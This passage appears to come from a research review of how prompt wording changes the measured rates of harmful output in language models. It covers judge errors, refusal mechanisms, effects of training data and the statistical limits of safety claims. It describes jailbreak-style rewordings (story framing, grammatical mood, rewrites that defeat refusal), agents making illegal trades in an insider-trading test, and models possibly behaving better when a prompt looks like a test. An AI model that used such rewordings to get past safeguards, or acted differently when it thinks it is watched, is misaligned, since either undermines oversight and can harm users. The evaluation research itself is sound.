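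Zhang's results also don't show that a judge would create a false difference between two wordings of a request, because its error rate would have to differ between the two sets of answers. Zhang cites separate evidence from Eiras and colleagues that this can happen. They found that small changes in the style of a model's output made a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful answers. Rewording a request can easily change the style of the answer.

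### Safety classifiers for images

Models that judge images have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that read both images and text. They asked each model whether an item was unsafe and used the probability of "unsafe" as the item's score. A company might block any item that scores above a threshold.

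The researchers worded the question in 15 ways and kept the items the same, so only the scoring could change. The standard deviation of a single item's score across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. An item would have a standard deviation of 0.30 if it scored 0.2 under half the wordings and 0.8 under the other half. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the company blocked that item would depend on the wording. Items whose scores varied more were more likely to get the wrong label.

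Averaging the scores from all 15 wordings gave a lower log loss than the best single wording on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Log loss is a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Averaging three wordings typically gave 60% of the improvement from averaging all 15. But the average wasn't necessarily a good judge. On one of the two benchmarks, it had a lower log loss than a constant guess for only two of the seven models.

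Weng and colleagues also used labelled examples from one benchmark to adjust the scores. On new items from that benchmark, the best adjusted single wording had a lower log loss than the adjusted average (0.546 against 0.566). On the other benchmark, the adjusted average did better (0.651 against 0.680). A correction that works on one kind of material may therefore work less well on another, which is a serious problem when comparing answers to different wordings.

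### How a judge can create a difference

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers to some plainly worded requests and 1,000 to the same requests reworded to ask for a story. In each set, 10% of the answers are harmful. The judge is good at assessing plain answers, but it often mistakes dark, harmless stories for dangerous advice and misses some dangerous advice hidden in other stories.

| | Plain wording | Story wording |
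|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 90 | 80 |
| Harmless answers the judge wrongly flags | 18 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Measured harm rate | 10.8% | 17.0% |

The measured difference is 6.2 points, although the true difference is zero. A standard significance test would give a probability of less than one in 10,000 that such a gap would arise by chance. That probability would be correct, because the gap comes from the judge's errors. Collecting more samples would only make the false result look more certain.

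The judge's errors can even reverse the order of the two harm rates, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out for comparisons between attacks. If 5% of the stories were harmful, half the rate for plain answers, the measured rate for stories would still be 13.5%.

If the judge's error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

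For the plain wording, this gives (10.8% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 10%. For the story wording, it gives (17% − 10%) / (80% − 10%), also 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled.

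The formula still works if the calibration set and the test contain different shares of harmful answers, but it fails if the judge's error rates differ between them. In the example, a researcher who measured the error rates only on plain answers and applied them to the stories would get (17% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 17%. The false difference would grow from 6.2 points to 7.

Each wording therefore needs its own calibration set. Similarly, for comparisons between models, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting how much the judge's quality (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) differs between them. A large difference is a reason not to use a shared correction, but a difference of zero doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. Suppose a judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% on one wording, and rates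 of 98% and 10% on another. Its quality is 88% on both, but if 10% of the answers to each wording were harmful, it would flag 10.8% of the answers to the first and 18.8% of the answers to the second. It is safer to compare the true and false positive rates separately.

The correction also adds uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless stories, and the judge's error rates on them match its true error rates. The corrected rate of 10% then has a standard error of about 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 18%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate, because most of the answers are harmless. Labelling 900 harmless stories would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide how many examples of each kind to label.

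The correction may be useless for very rare harms. If the measured rate is 1.5% and the false positive rate is 2%, the formula gives a negative rate. The researcher can conclude that the true rate is low, but the judge isn't accurate enough to show how low.

### Checking the judge

Human labels help only if the people labeling are consistent, and the simplest measure of consistency is how often two people agree. This measure can be misleading when harmful answers are rare. Suppose a person and a judge each flag 50 of 1,000 answers as harmful, but only 20 of those answers are the same. They disagree on 60 answers and agree on the other 940, or 94%, even though the judge missed 30 of the 50 answers the person flagged.

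Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the person and the judge each flagged 5% of the answers at random, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of them. With 94% agreement, kappa is therefore (94% − 90.5%) / (100% − 90.5%), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

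In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the judge agreed with the majority of the students with a kappa of 0.92, though this fell to 0.67 for questions about stories. When Zhang gave the same judge different instructions, the average kappa between pairs of instructions was only 0.62. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions were best. Zhang concludes that the benchmark is "under-specified" and leaves open whether it is inaccurate.

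Kappa can't replace the two error rates, because it also depends on how common harmful answers are. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of the answers are harmful, its kappa with a perfect human labeller is 0.85. If 1% are harmful, its kappa is 0.46, although its error rates haven't changed. A lower kappa on one wording may therefore mean only that the wording produced fewer harmful answers.

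A second judge is cheaper than human labels but gives weaker evidence. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that disagreement between two judges doesn't by itself show that one of them is wrong. Similar models may also make similar mistakes, so two judges can agree and both be wrong. A second judge is most useful when its weaknesses differ from the first one's, for example if it reads Chinese better.

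A comparison of judges also has to use the same instructions. In a supplementary test, Zhang divided the 12 sets of instructions among three judge models. GLM-5 appeared to be the strictest, with an average harm rate of 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GLM-5 had received only the third wordings. Sonnet's average with those was about 17%, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two on the same instructions.

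Scoring what an agent does, rather than what it writes, avoids most of these problems. A fixed rule can check whether the agent called a forbidden tool, and the rule won't become stricter when the agent's writing style changes.

### A test that found little sensitivity

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that partly uses this approach, found that rewording the prompt made little difference. It tested how well models perform the stages of penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. It compared the models' analysis with expert answers and ran the attack code the models wrote to see whether it worked.

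The researchers paraphrased each of their prompt templates once, and two of the researchers checked that the meaning was the same. Across 24 comparisons on three models, scores on a scale from 0 to 1 changed by an average of 0.032. The largest change was in the share of known weaknesses that GPT-3.5-turbo found, which fell from 0.41 to 0.25. The success rate of the attack code changed by no more than 0.03 on any model.

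This supports the view that a model's skill is fairly stable when the scoring is sound. But with only one paraphrase per template, the test can't show how much worse another wording might be. It also provides little evidence about refusals, because the researchers reran any request that a model refused and left the refusal out of the score. Even a wording that made refusals much more common would therefore barely have affected the results. Refusals were rare in the main experiment, at six in 648 runs of the stages that produced attack code.

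### Which findings could the judge explain?

The results for agents are among the hardest to explain by scoring. Llama's rate of illegal trades changed with the company's name, and a trade either happened or didn't. The effect of tool names on attacks was also measured with fixed rules about which tool the agent used. Ganguli and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with court records, so scoring also can't explain why the recidivism predictions changed when the prompt mentioned race.

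The early formatting results are much more open to this objection. Their large spreads in accuracy may come partly from rigid scoring, and checking this would require a new test with a scoring method that recognises equivalent answers.

Scoring errors could explain some of the changes Zhou and colleagues found more easily than others. If the judge's false positive rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the Chinese answers, that alone would explain why GPT-4o-mini's harm rate rose when they translated the requests. Repeating the English requests doesn't rule this out, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. The largest decrease, DeepSeek-V3's on the indirect versions, is harder to explain this way, because the judge would have had to miss almost two thirds of the harmful answers it had previously caught.

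Small judging errors matter more in the experiment by Angell and colleagues, which counted a request if the judge labelled any of 100 answers harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests counted rose from 11% with the original wordings to 61% with the worst rewrites. Even if no answer were harmful, a judge could produce those figures by wrongly flagging 0.12% of the answers to the originals and 0.94% of the answers to the rewrites, assuming the same error rate for every request within each set. Drawing new samples doesn't remove this problem, because the researchers chose the worst rewrites using the judge's labels and may have picked some whose answers it regularly mislabels.

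False positives are unlikely to explain the whole increase, though. The judge's error rate on the rewrites would have to be several hundred times its highest possible rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers to the original wordings, assuming its errors were spread evenly. The rewrites with estimated harm rates of 28% and 45% are stronger evidence, because false positives could explain those rates only if the judge mislabeled more than a quarter of the answers, which people could check by reading a few dozen of them.

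## Why can a small edit change the output so much?

Scoring errors can't explain every large effect of wording, so part of the explanation must be how a model turns a prompt into an answer, and some of that is simple arithmetic.

### Near a threshold and far from it

The log-odds *s* of harmful output determine the harm rate *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

This curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. An edit that adds 3 to the log-odds therefore has very different effects at different starting points:

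| Log-odds | Harm rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 1.5 | 18% to 82% | 64 points | 4.5-fold |
| −9 to −6 | 0.012% to 0.25% | 0.23 points | 20-fold |

In the insider-trading scenario, Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 43.0% of runs with one company name and 88.3% with another, a tenfold rise in the odds. In a model that made the trade once in 10,000 runs, the same rise would give about one trade in 1,000, and a test of 300 runs would have a 74% chance of containing no trades. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 might therefore react to the wording as strongly as Llama does without the results showing it. They would still be much safer, because they start so much further from the threshold for making the trade.

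For the same reason, a few borderline requests can account for most of a change in the average rate of harmful answers. Suppose the log-odds of a harmful answer are −9 for each of 100 requests and −1.5 for each of five others, and the model answers each request once. Adding 3 to all the log-odds raises the expected number of harmful answers by 3.2 among the five and by only 0.2 among the 100.

Lower temperatures make the curve steeper. If a choice between two tokens decides the outcome, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds. An edit that moved the rate of harmful output from 18% to 82% at temperature 1 would move it from 5% to 95% at temperature 0.5, and from 0% to 100% at temperature 0.

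Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether separate influences on a model add up in log-odds. They put up to 128 example answers typical of some personality into the prompt. Separately, they altered the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They then measured how likely the model was to answer yes-or-no questions as that personality would, and fitted a formula that in outline is

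log-odds = starting value + evidence from the examples + effect of the altered activations.

On Llama-3.1-8B data not used for fitting, the predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Near the midpoint, a small change in either influence could shift the answers suddenly. The experiment supports the curve, but it used lists of examples and one-word answers, so it doesn't show how strongly rewording a prompt influences the output.

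Some rewordings shift the log-odds of a harmful answer by more than the curve can explain. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, the worst rewrite of the request about foreigners raised the log-odds of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B by about 7, even on a cautious estimate of the original rate.

### How the first words settle the rest

Because each token depends on the ones before it, an answer that begins with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. In simplified form,

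harm rate = P(refusal opening) × P(harm after a refusal opening) + P(compliant opening) × P(harm after a compliant opening).

Suppose 0.1% of answers that open with a refusal turn out harmful, compared with 80% of those that open by complying. If an edit raises the chance of a compliant opening from 2% to 20%, the harm rate rises from 1.7% to 16%. If only 10% of answers with a compliant opening were harmful, because the model usually stopped complying partway through, the same edit would raise the harm rate from 0.3% to 2.1%.

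*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a general method for finding "forking tokens", which are tokens that lead to a very different outcome when replaced. The method generates one answer, swaps in likely alternatives at each token position and samples complete continuations from each alternative.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how the opening words of an answer affect harmful output in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave pre-trained models 330 harmful requests and made every answer begin with a stock refusal phrase. Llama-2-7B's harm rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma-7B's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Because the researchers set the opening themselves, this is causal evidence that the first words affect the rest of the answer.

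Safety training seemed to rely on this. The safety-trained models differed from the pre-trained ones mainly in the first few tokens of an answer, and they often continued a harmful answer that had already begun. Qi and colleagues attribute this to how the models are trained. People rarely write training examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal gets almost no feedback on what it does after a harmful opening.

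Later training methods suppress unsafe answers beyond the early tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how strongly training suppressed each token of unsafe answers. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 across three models with a standard method and 9.0 with the paper's own method. If the early-token explanation is right, small edits should matter less in models trained this way, because a compliant opening would lead to a harmful answer less often.

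### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning first, which gives them more places to branch. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models of this kind with 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, a model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning and then five answers to follow each one. A judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores:

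| Model | Same request | Same request and same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no effect, because the first column is calculated from 25 answers at a time and the second from groups of five. Suppose 24 of the 25 answers score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation of all 25 is about 0.2, but four of the five groups have a standard deviation of 0, so the average over the groups is below 0.1. This could explain much of the drop in the first three models, though not GPT-OSS-20B's fall from 0.045 to 0.003. Shuffling the answers to each request among its five pieces of reasoning would show how much of the drop is due to group size.

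Individual requests give clearer evidence. For one request to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, three of the five pieces of reasoning led to refusals in all ten answers drawn from each, and the other two led to full compliance in all ten. This pattern would almost never occur by chance.

In that model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome, at least on requests the researchers had picked because the reasoning mattered so much. They fixed the opening sentence and let the model write the rest 15 times. Two openings with nearly the same meaning gave average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. The same sentences gave 0.13 and 1.00 on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, perhaps because both models had learned by imitating the same larger model. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developer trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome was determined more gradually. But that model is also larger,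 so the training may not be the reason.

These experiments changed the model's own text rather than the user's prompt. They show that a small difference early in the response can decide the outcome, but not how often an edit to the prompt causes such a difference. To test whether rewording a request changes the output by changing the opening of the response, a researcher would reword the request, record how often each kind of opening appears, and check whether holding the opening constant removes the effect.

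### Registering harm without refusing

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that in each tested model, one direction controlled refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases in the model's activations. Strengthening this one made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model refuse far fewer harmful ones. If refusal depends largely on the strength of one pattern, an edit that changes that strength slightly can change whether the model refuses a borderline request, regardless of what the edit means.

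Describing refusal as a single direction now looks like a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds, such as refusing for safety reasons and declining because a request is unclear. Strengthening any of them still produced a similar trade-off between proper and needless refusals. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a single direction captured refusal less cleanly in reasoning models.

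A model can also encode a request as harmful without refusing it. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the end of the user's request with activations just before the answer begins. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for harmful requests that it refused, but just before the answer, they resembled those for harmless requests that it answered.

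That is only a correlation, so the researchers also strengthened each direction while asking the models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction moved the replies towards yes, while strengthening the refusal direction tended to leave them at no. If the two directions had represented the same thing, both changes should have moved the replies the same way.

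According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the signal of harm becomes easier to detect the longer a harmful answer continues.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* that the effects of a harm signal on judging and refusing can also differ by type of harm. In a Qwen model, strengthening the signal specific to hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. Strengthening the signal for illegal activity raised the share judged harmful by 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1%. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so they may have missed some.

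An edit could therefore change whether the model refuses without changing its internal assessment of harm. To show that this happens, researchers need an experiment that changes the wording.

### What training examples teach about wording

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, in seven other grammatical forms, and gave every version to 16 safety-trained models. They counted a request as a failure if any of ten answers was harmful. Depending on the model, the failure rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the worst of the other forms than for the commands. Picking the worst of seven forms usually inflates such a gap, but the same form was worst for all 16 models, so luck can't explain much of it.

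The signs of harm in the models' activations changed much less. The researchers built a simple classifier from the activations for commands, and it separated harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy in every grammatical form. But they tested only about 60 requests per form, so they could have missed a drop of several percentage points.

Klerings and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model that was more active for commands. When they strengthened it on harmful requests that were not phrased as commands, the model refused every one it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount turned 18% of those answers into refusals. The researchers think any disturbance can change the outcome for a request close to the threshold between answering and refusing. That would explain why a neutral rewording sometimes changes as many outcomes as the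 wording under study.

The perfect result for the grammar feature is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers selected the feature partly for its influence on refusal and then picked a strength that would cross the threshold. Weakening the feature in commands removed only 23% of refusals, so grammar is at most part of what determines refusal.

Retraining provides better evidence about the cause. In three public collections of training data, commands made up 59% to 87% of user prompts, depending on the collection and the stage of training. Klerings and colleagues trained copies of a pre-trained Llama model on the same general data with different safety examples, and again counted a failure if any of ten answers was harmful:

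| Safety examples | Failure rate, commands | Failure rate, worst form for the untreated model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% |
| Commands only | 0% | 85% |
| Varied grammatical forms | 23% | 8% |

Safety examples phrased as commands barely made the worst form safer. Varied examples fixed that but made commands less safe, probably because fewer of the safety examples were commands. The fall from 85% to 8% is far larger than the differences Fraser and colleagues found between training seeds, so the choice of examples almost certainly caused it. The experiment tested only one 8-billion-parameter model, after a short training run.

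Training can also tie refusal to individual words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained with stock refusal statements for a chosen keyword became less willing to answer requests containing that word. Models trained on explanations without a stock phrase refused fewer harmless requests. Even a fixed opening that didn't mention safety led to more needless refusals than explanations alone.

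### Where the harmful text comes from

After an edit gets a prompt past refusal, the model still has to generate the harmful text, and it seems to do this through a partly separate mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's parameters to zero (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion). Harmful answers became much less common, even in tests designed to defeat refusal, but the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks. Parameters identified from one type of harm also mattered for others, and setting random parameters of similar size to zero didn't have the same effect.

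The parameters are therefore necessary but not sufficient for much of the harmful output. The experiment didn't compare different wordings of the same requests, so it can't show whether an edit affects this mechanism or only the decision to refuse.

Another causal study, *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026), used pairs of prompts that differed by a few keywords, one harmful and one harmless. (This is a different Ganguli from the lead author of the recidivism experiment.) The researchers replaced activations from the harmful prompt with those from the harmless one. Replacements in the late layers, though not the very last, brought the next-token probabilities closest to those for the harmless prompt. This result has limited relevance to rewording, because the keywords change what the user is asking for and a model ought to react to them. Applying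 the same method to pairs that ask for the same thing would show where in the model a rewording has its effect.

### Had the model seen the test before?

Test prompts published on the internet can end up in training data, and Aithos suspects that this explains the higher violation rates on its published insider-trading scenario. If so, the published text should produce more violations than new versions with the same facts and length, and models trained before its publication should not show this difference.

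The results fit neither prediction well. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 also had elevated violation rates on new versions of about the same length, so they weren't reacting only to the exact text. Violations by Claude Haiku 3, an older model, also peaked around the published version. Anthropic gives August 2023 as the cut-off for that model's training data, and the scenario appeared in November 2023, so some property of the text other than its presence in the training data must have caused that peak.

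Exposure to the scenario could also either raise or lower violations. Published accounts describe GPT-4 making the illegal trade, so a model might learn to continue the story that way. But a developer might use the scenario to train a model to refuse. The original researchers marked their data with a canary string so that developers can filter it out, but this works only if developers do so and every copy includes the string.

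A developer could test this explanation directly by training two copies of a model, one with the published text and one without. If exposure is the cause, only the first copy should have an unusually high violation rate on that text.

### Does the prompt look like a test?

Models might also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. A scenario with an invented company, heavy pressure and an easy chance to break the law may not resemble ordinary work. An edit that made it more realistic could raise the violation rate, even if the dilemma stayed the same.

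A reaction to an artificial-looking situation is hard to separate from a reaction to danger. Attacks on agents succeeded less often when a tool's name included a word such as "poisoning". The agent may have taken the word as a warning, but few real companies would give a tool that name, so it may also have made the situation look artificial. A researcher could separate these explanations by testing realistic and artificial names, each with and without a threat word. On the MCPTox benchmark, long neutral names also made attacks on GPT-5-mini less successful. That would fit a reaction to artificial names, but the success rate alone can't show whether the names seemed artificial to the model.

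Asking a model whether each prompt looks like a test would show only a correlation between its ratings and its refusals, because the prompts it rates as tests may also contain the most danger words, and those words could cause the refusals. A model's written reasoning is also limited evidence, since it may mention a test that had no effect on the answer or omit a cue that did. Stronger evidence would come from changing how realistic the prompts are while keeping the danger the same, or from strengthening an internal signal for "this is a test" and counting refusals, as Zhao and colleagues did with the signal for harmfulness.

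Stable results raise the same doubt. Claude Sonnet 4 may have consistently refused in the insider-trading scenario because it follows a general rule against such trades, or because every version looked like a test.

### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
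|---|---|---|
| The request is close to the threshold | Unrelated edits of the same size also change the outcome, in both directions | Only one kind of edit has an effect |
| The opening decides the rest | Fixing the opening removes most of the effect | The effect remains with the same opening |
| Training examples favour certain forms | The same forms fail across many requests, and retraining changes which ones | Retraining on varied forms makes no difference |
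| The model saw the published test | The published text stands out, but only in models exposed to it | Models without exposure show the same pattern |
| The prompt looks like a test | Edits matter when they change how realistic the prompt seems | Equally realistic versions still differ |

Zhou and colleagues found that rewording made models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, which fits the idea that these requests were close to the threshold for refusal. That idea doesn't explain why one grammatical form was the worst for all 16 models that Klerings and colleagues tested. The models' training examples explain this better, and the retraining experiment supports that explanation.

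Researchers don't yet know why the company name affects the violation rate in the insider-trading scenario. Llama-3.3-70B's parameters are public, so they could measure whether "Phoenix" changes the model's internal signal of harm, its internal signal of refusal or the opening of its answer. If they found such a change, they could reverse it alone and see whether the violation rate returns to its level under the other names.

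## What can a safety claim say when results depend on wording?

Companies release models before anyone has explained effects like that of the company name, so their safety claims rest on test results that another wording might have changed. How much this weakens a claim depends on what it covers. A test that finds a harm rate of about 2% might lead a company to make any of these claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How variation across wordings weakens it |
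|---|---|---|
| On these 300 prompts, 2% of the model's answers are harmful | Repeated samples of each prompt and a reliable judge | It doesn't, but the claim covers no other prompts |
| Across all requests of this kind from users, 2% of answers are harmful | Prompts picked at random from those requests | A few wordings may not represent the rest |
| No wording on this list of 20 has a harm rate above 2% | Enough samples of every wording on the list | A wording that isn't on the list may be worse |
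| Model A is safer than model B | The same prompts, number of samples and scoring for both, with the judge checked on each | Another wording may reverse the order |

### From the tested prompts to other prompts

Suppose a tester runs 300 prompts many times, and six always produce harmful output while the other 294 never do. The harm rate on these prompts is 2%, with almost no uncertainty. If the 300 are a random sample of user prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate across all user prompts is about 0.7% to 4.3%, and running the same 300 again won't narrow it.

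The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published *New Report*, a summary of its publication AI 800-3, in February 2026. The summary distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The two estimates can be nearly equal, but the uncertainty interval is wider for the broader population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on that population.

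For harmful output, that population has to include the ways people phrase their requests as well as the subjects they ask about. A test could cover 300 kinds of fraud and still phrase every request as a command. Grammatical form made a large difference in the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, so the test's results could be badly wrong for users who ask questions instead.

Open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model fail, can't replace random selection. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that it is good at discovering problems but doesn't estimate how common they are. A tester who finds 50 failures in a week still doesn't know whether users will run into them daily or never.

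A comparison of two models can also depend on the claim being tested. In Zhou and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same harm rate with the original wording, but Flash's union rate was 20.5% and Pro's was 27.8%. A company would call the two models equal if it expected users to ask only once, but would choose Flash if it was worried about users who rephrase.

### What can a test with no harmful output prove?

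Safety-trained models often produce no harmful output in a test, but that doesn't mean the harm rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful output in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

For 1,000 samples of one wording, the bound is 0.3%, and it applies only to that wording. It also requires independent samples, so 1,000 nearly identical answers at temperature 0 provide little more evidence than one answer. Finally, it assumes that the judge detects every harmful answer. If the judge detects only 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.37%.

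The same formula applies to wordings. Suppose a tester picks 30 wordings at random and establishes that none is unsafe. Then *n* is 30, and up to 9.5% of all wordings could still be unsafe. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 wordings.

In practice, the tester can't be certain that a wording is safe. Suppose an unsafe wording is one that produces harmful output 1% of the time. In ten samples, it would produce none 90% of the time. The table shows how many wordings could still be unsafe after a test of 30 random wordings with no harmful output:

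| Samples of each wording | Share of all wordings that could still be unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 300 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |

With ten samples of each wording, the test rules out almost nothing about wordings of this kind. Taking more than a few hundred samples of each wording hardly improves the bound, because it is then limited by the number of wordings tested.

A tester who cares about the average harm rate should spread the samples across many wordings. If one sample from each of 1,000 random wordings yields no harmful output, the upper bound on the average harm rate over all wordings is 0.3%. The same number of outputs from a single wording would support a claim about that wording only. But the 0.3% bound still allows one wording in 400 to produce harmful output every time.

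To make a worst-case claim about a list of 20 wordings, a tester needs a full set of samples for each wording. If 1,000 samples of each contain no harmful output, the upper bound for the worst of the 20 is still 0.3%. This bound needs no correction for the number of wordings, because the worst one, whichever it is, was itself sampled 1,000 times without producing harmful output.

A test can't put a bound on how many untested wordings are unsafe if the researcher picked the tested ones by hand. The calculation for 30 wordings assumes that if 10% of all wordings are unsafe, each pick has a 10% chance of being unsafe. A researcher who writes 30 clear, polite questions might have almost no chance of writing an unsafe one, even if half the wordings that people use are unsafe. A researcher who picks wordings because they look dangerous will tend to overestimate how common unsafe wordings are. Hand-picked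 wordings can prove that a problem exists, since that takes only one unsafe wording, but they can't show that unsafe wordings are rare.

Paraphrases written by a language model are an intermediate case. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite each request 25 times, which gives a sample that supports claims about Grok-3's paraphrases. People type in fragments, make spelling mistakes and add irrelevant details, so their wordings may be safer or more dangerous than Grok-3's.

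### Does the variation matter?

For common and minor harms, a developer may need only the average rate of harm across wordings. Suppose half of users' wordings lead to a rude reply 1% of the time and the other half 3% of the time. A million requests, split evenly between the two, will produce about 20,000 rude replies, the same as if every wording had a rate of 2%. The total would change only if users began to phrase their requests differently, and with millions of users the mix of wordings probably changes slowly.

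Some of the experiments support this view. Rewording reliably raised the average harm rate in only one of the 20 comparisons by Zhou and colleagues. For *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model with publicly known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to defeat a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks often made the model's answers to dangerous requests less detailed.

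The average rate of harmful output over ordinary wordings is a poor guide to rare and severe harms, which may come mostly from a few unusual wordings. Even a low average doesn't limit what someone who wants a harmful answer can obtain, because that person can keep searching for a wording that works.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different harms. An average is enough for rude replies. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a developer needs evidence about the worst wordings, which a random sample of ordinary requests will not supply. A claim about fraud should include both an average and a worst case over a stated set of wordings, because fraud is common and people deliberately seek help with it.

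### Small test sets and a disputed comparison

Many published results are too imprecise even for claims about an average. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them. If 75 of 150 prompts produce harmful output, the 95% interval for the rate of harmful output runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues expect the true uncertainty about real use to be much larger, because users' prompts don't come from the same simple distribution as the test prompts.

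They illustrate the problem with a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which claimed that OpenAI's o1 was better than earlier leading models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the results on two public test sets from a published chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the comparison on harmful requests with the paper's human labels:

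| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 313 harmful requests refused, according to an automatic judge | 87.5% | 78.9% | 0.004 |
| The same, according to people | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |
| 250 harmless requests answered | 92.8% | 88.8% | 0.12 |

The claim requires o1 to be better on both harmful and harmless requests, and the difference on harmless ones could be chance. Human checks of the answers showed that the judge had created most of the seemingly secure difference on harmful ones by underrating Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by only 4.5. Beyer and colleagues add that the original paper's conclusions remain sound, but only because that paper also used larger internal test sets.

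The original test is stricter than necessary because it treats the two models as if they had answered unrelated prompts, although both received the same 250 harmless requests. Of these, o1 wrongly refused an estimated 18 and Claude an estimated 28. If Claude also refused at least 13 of the 18 that o1 refused, a paired test would find the difference significant at the 5% level. That much overlap is plausible, since some harmless requests mislead many models, but totals from a chart can't confirm it.

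Beyer and colleagues also found that technical details of the prompt can affect a result. They ran one type of attack against Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts and varied the chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's message. The attack success rate was 77% with the template that Meta recommends and 85% with the default template of a popular software library. That is a net change of eight prompts, so chance might explain it. Still, two research groups could easily use different templates without noticing, and then attribute the difference in their results to something else.

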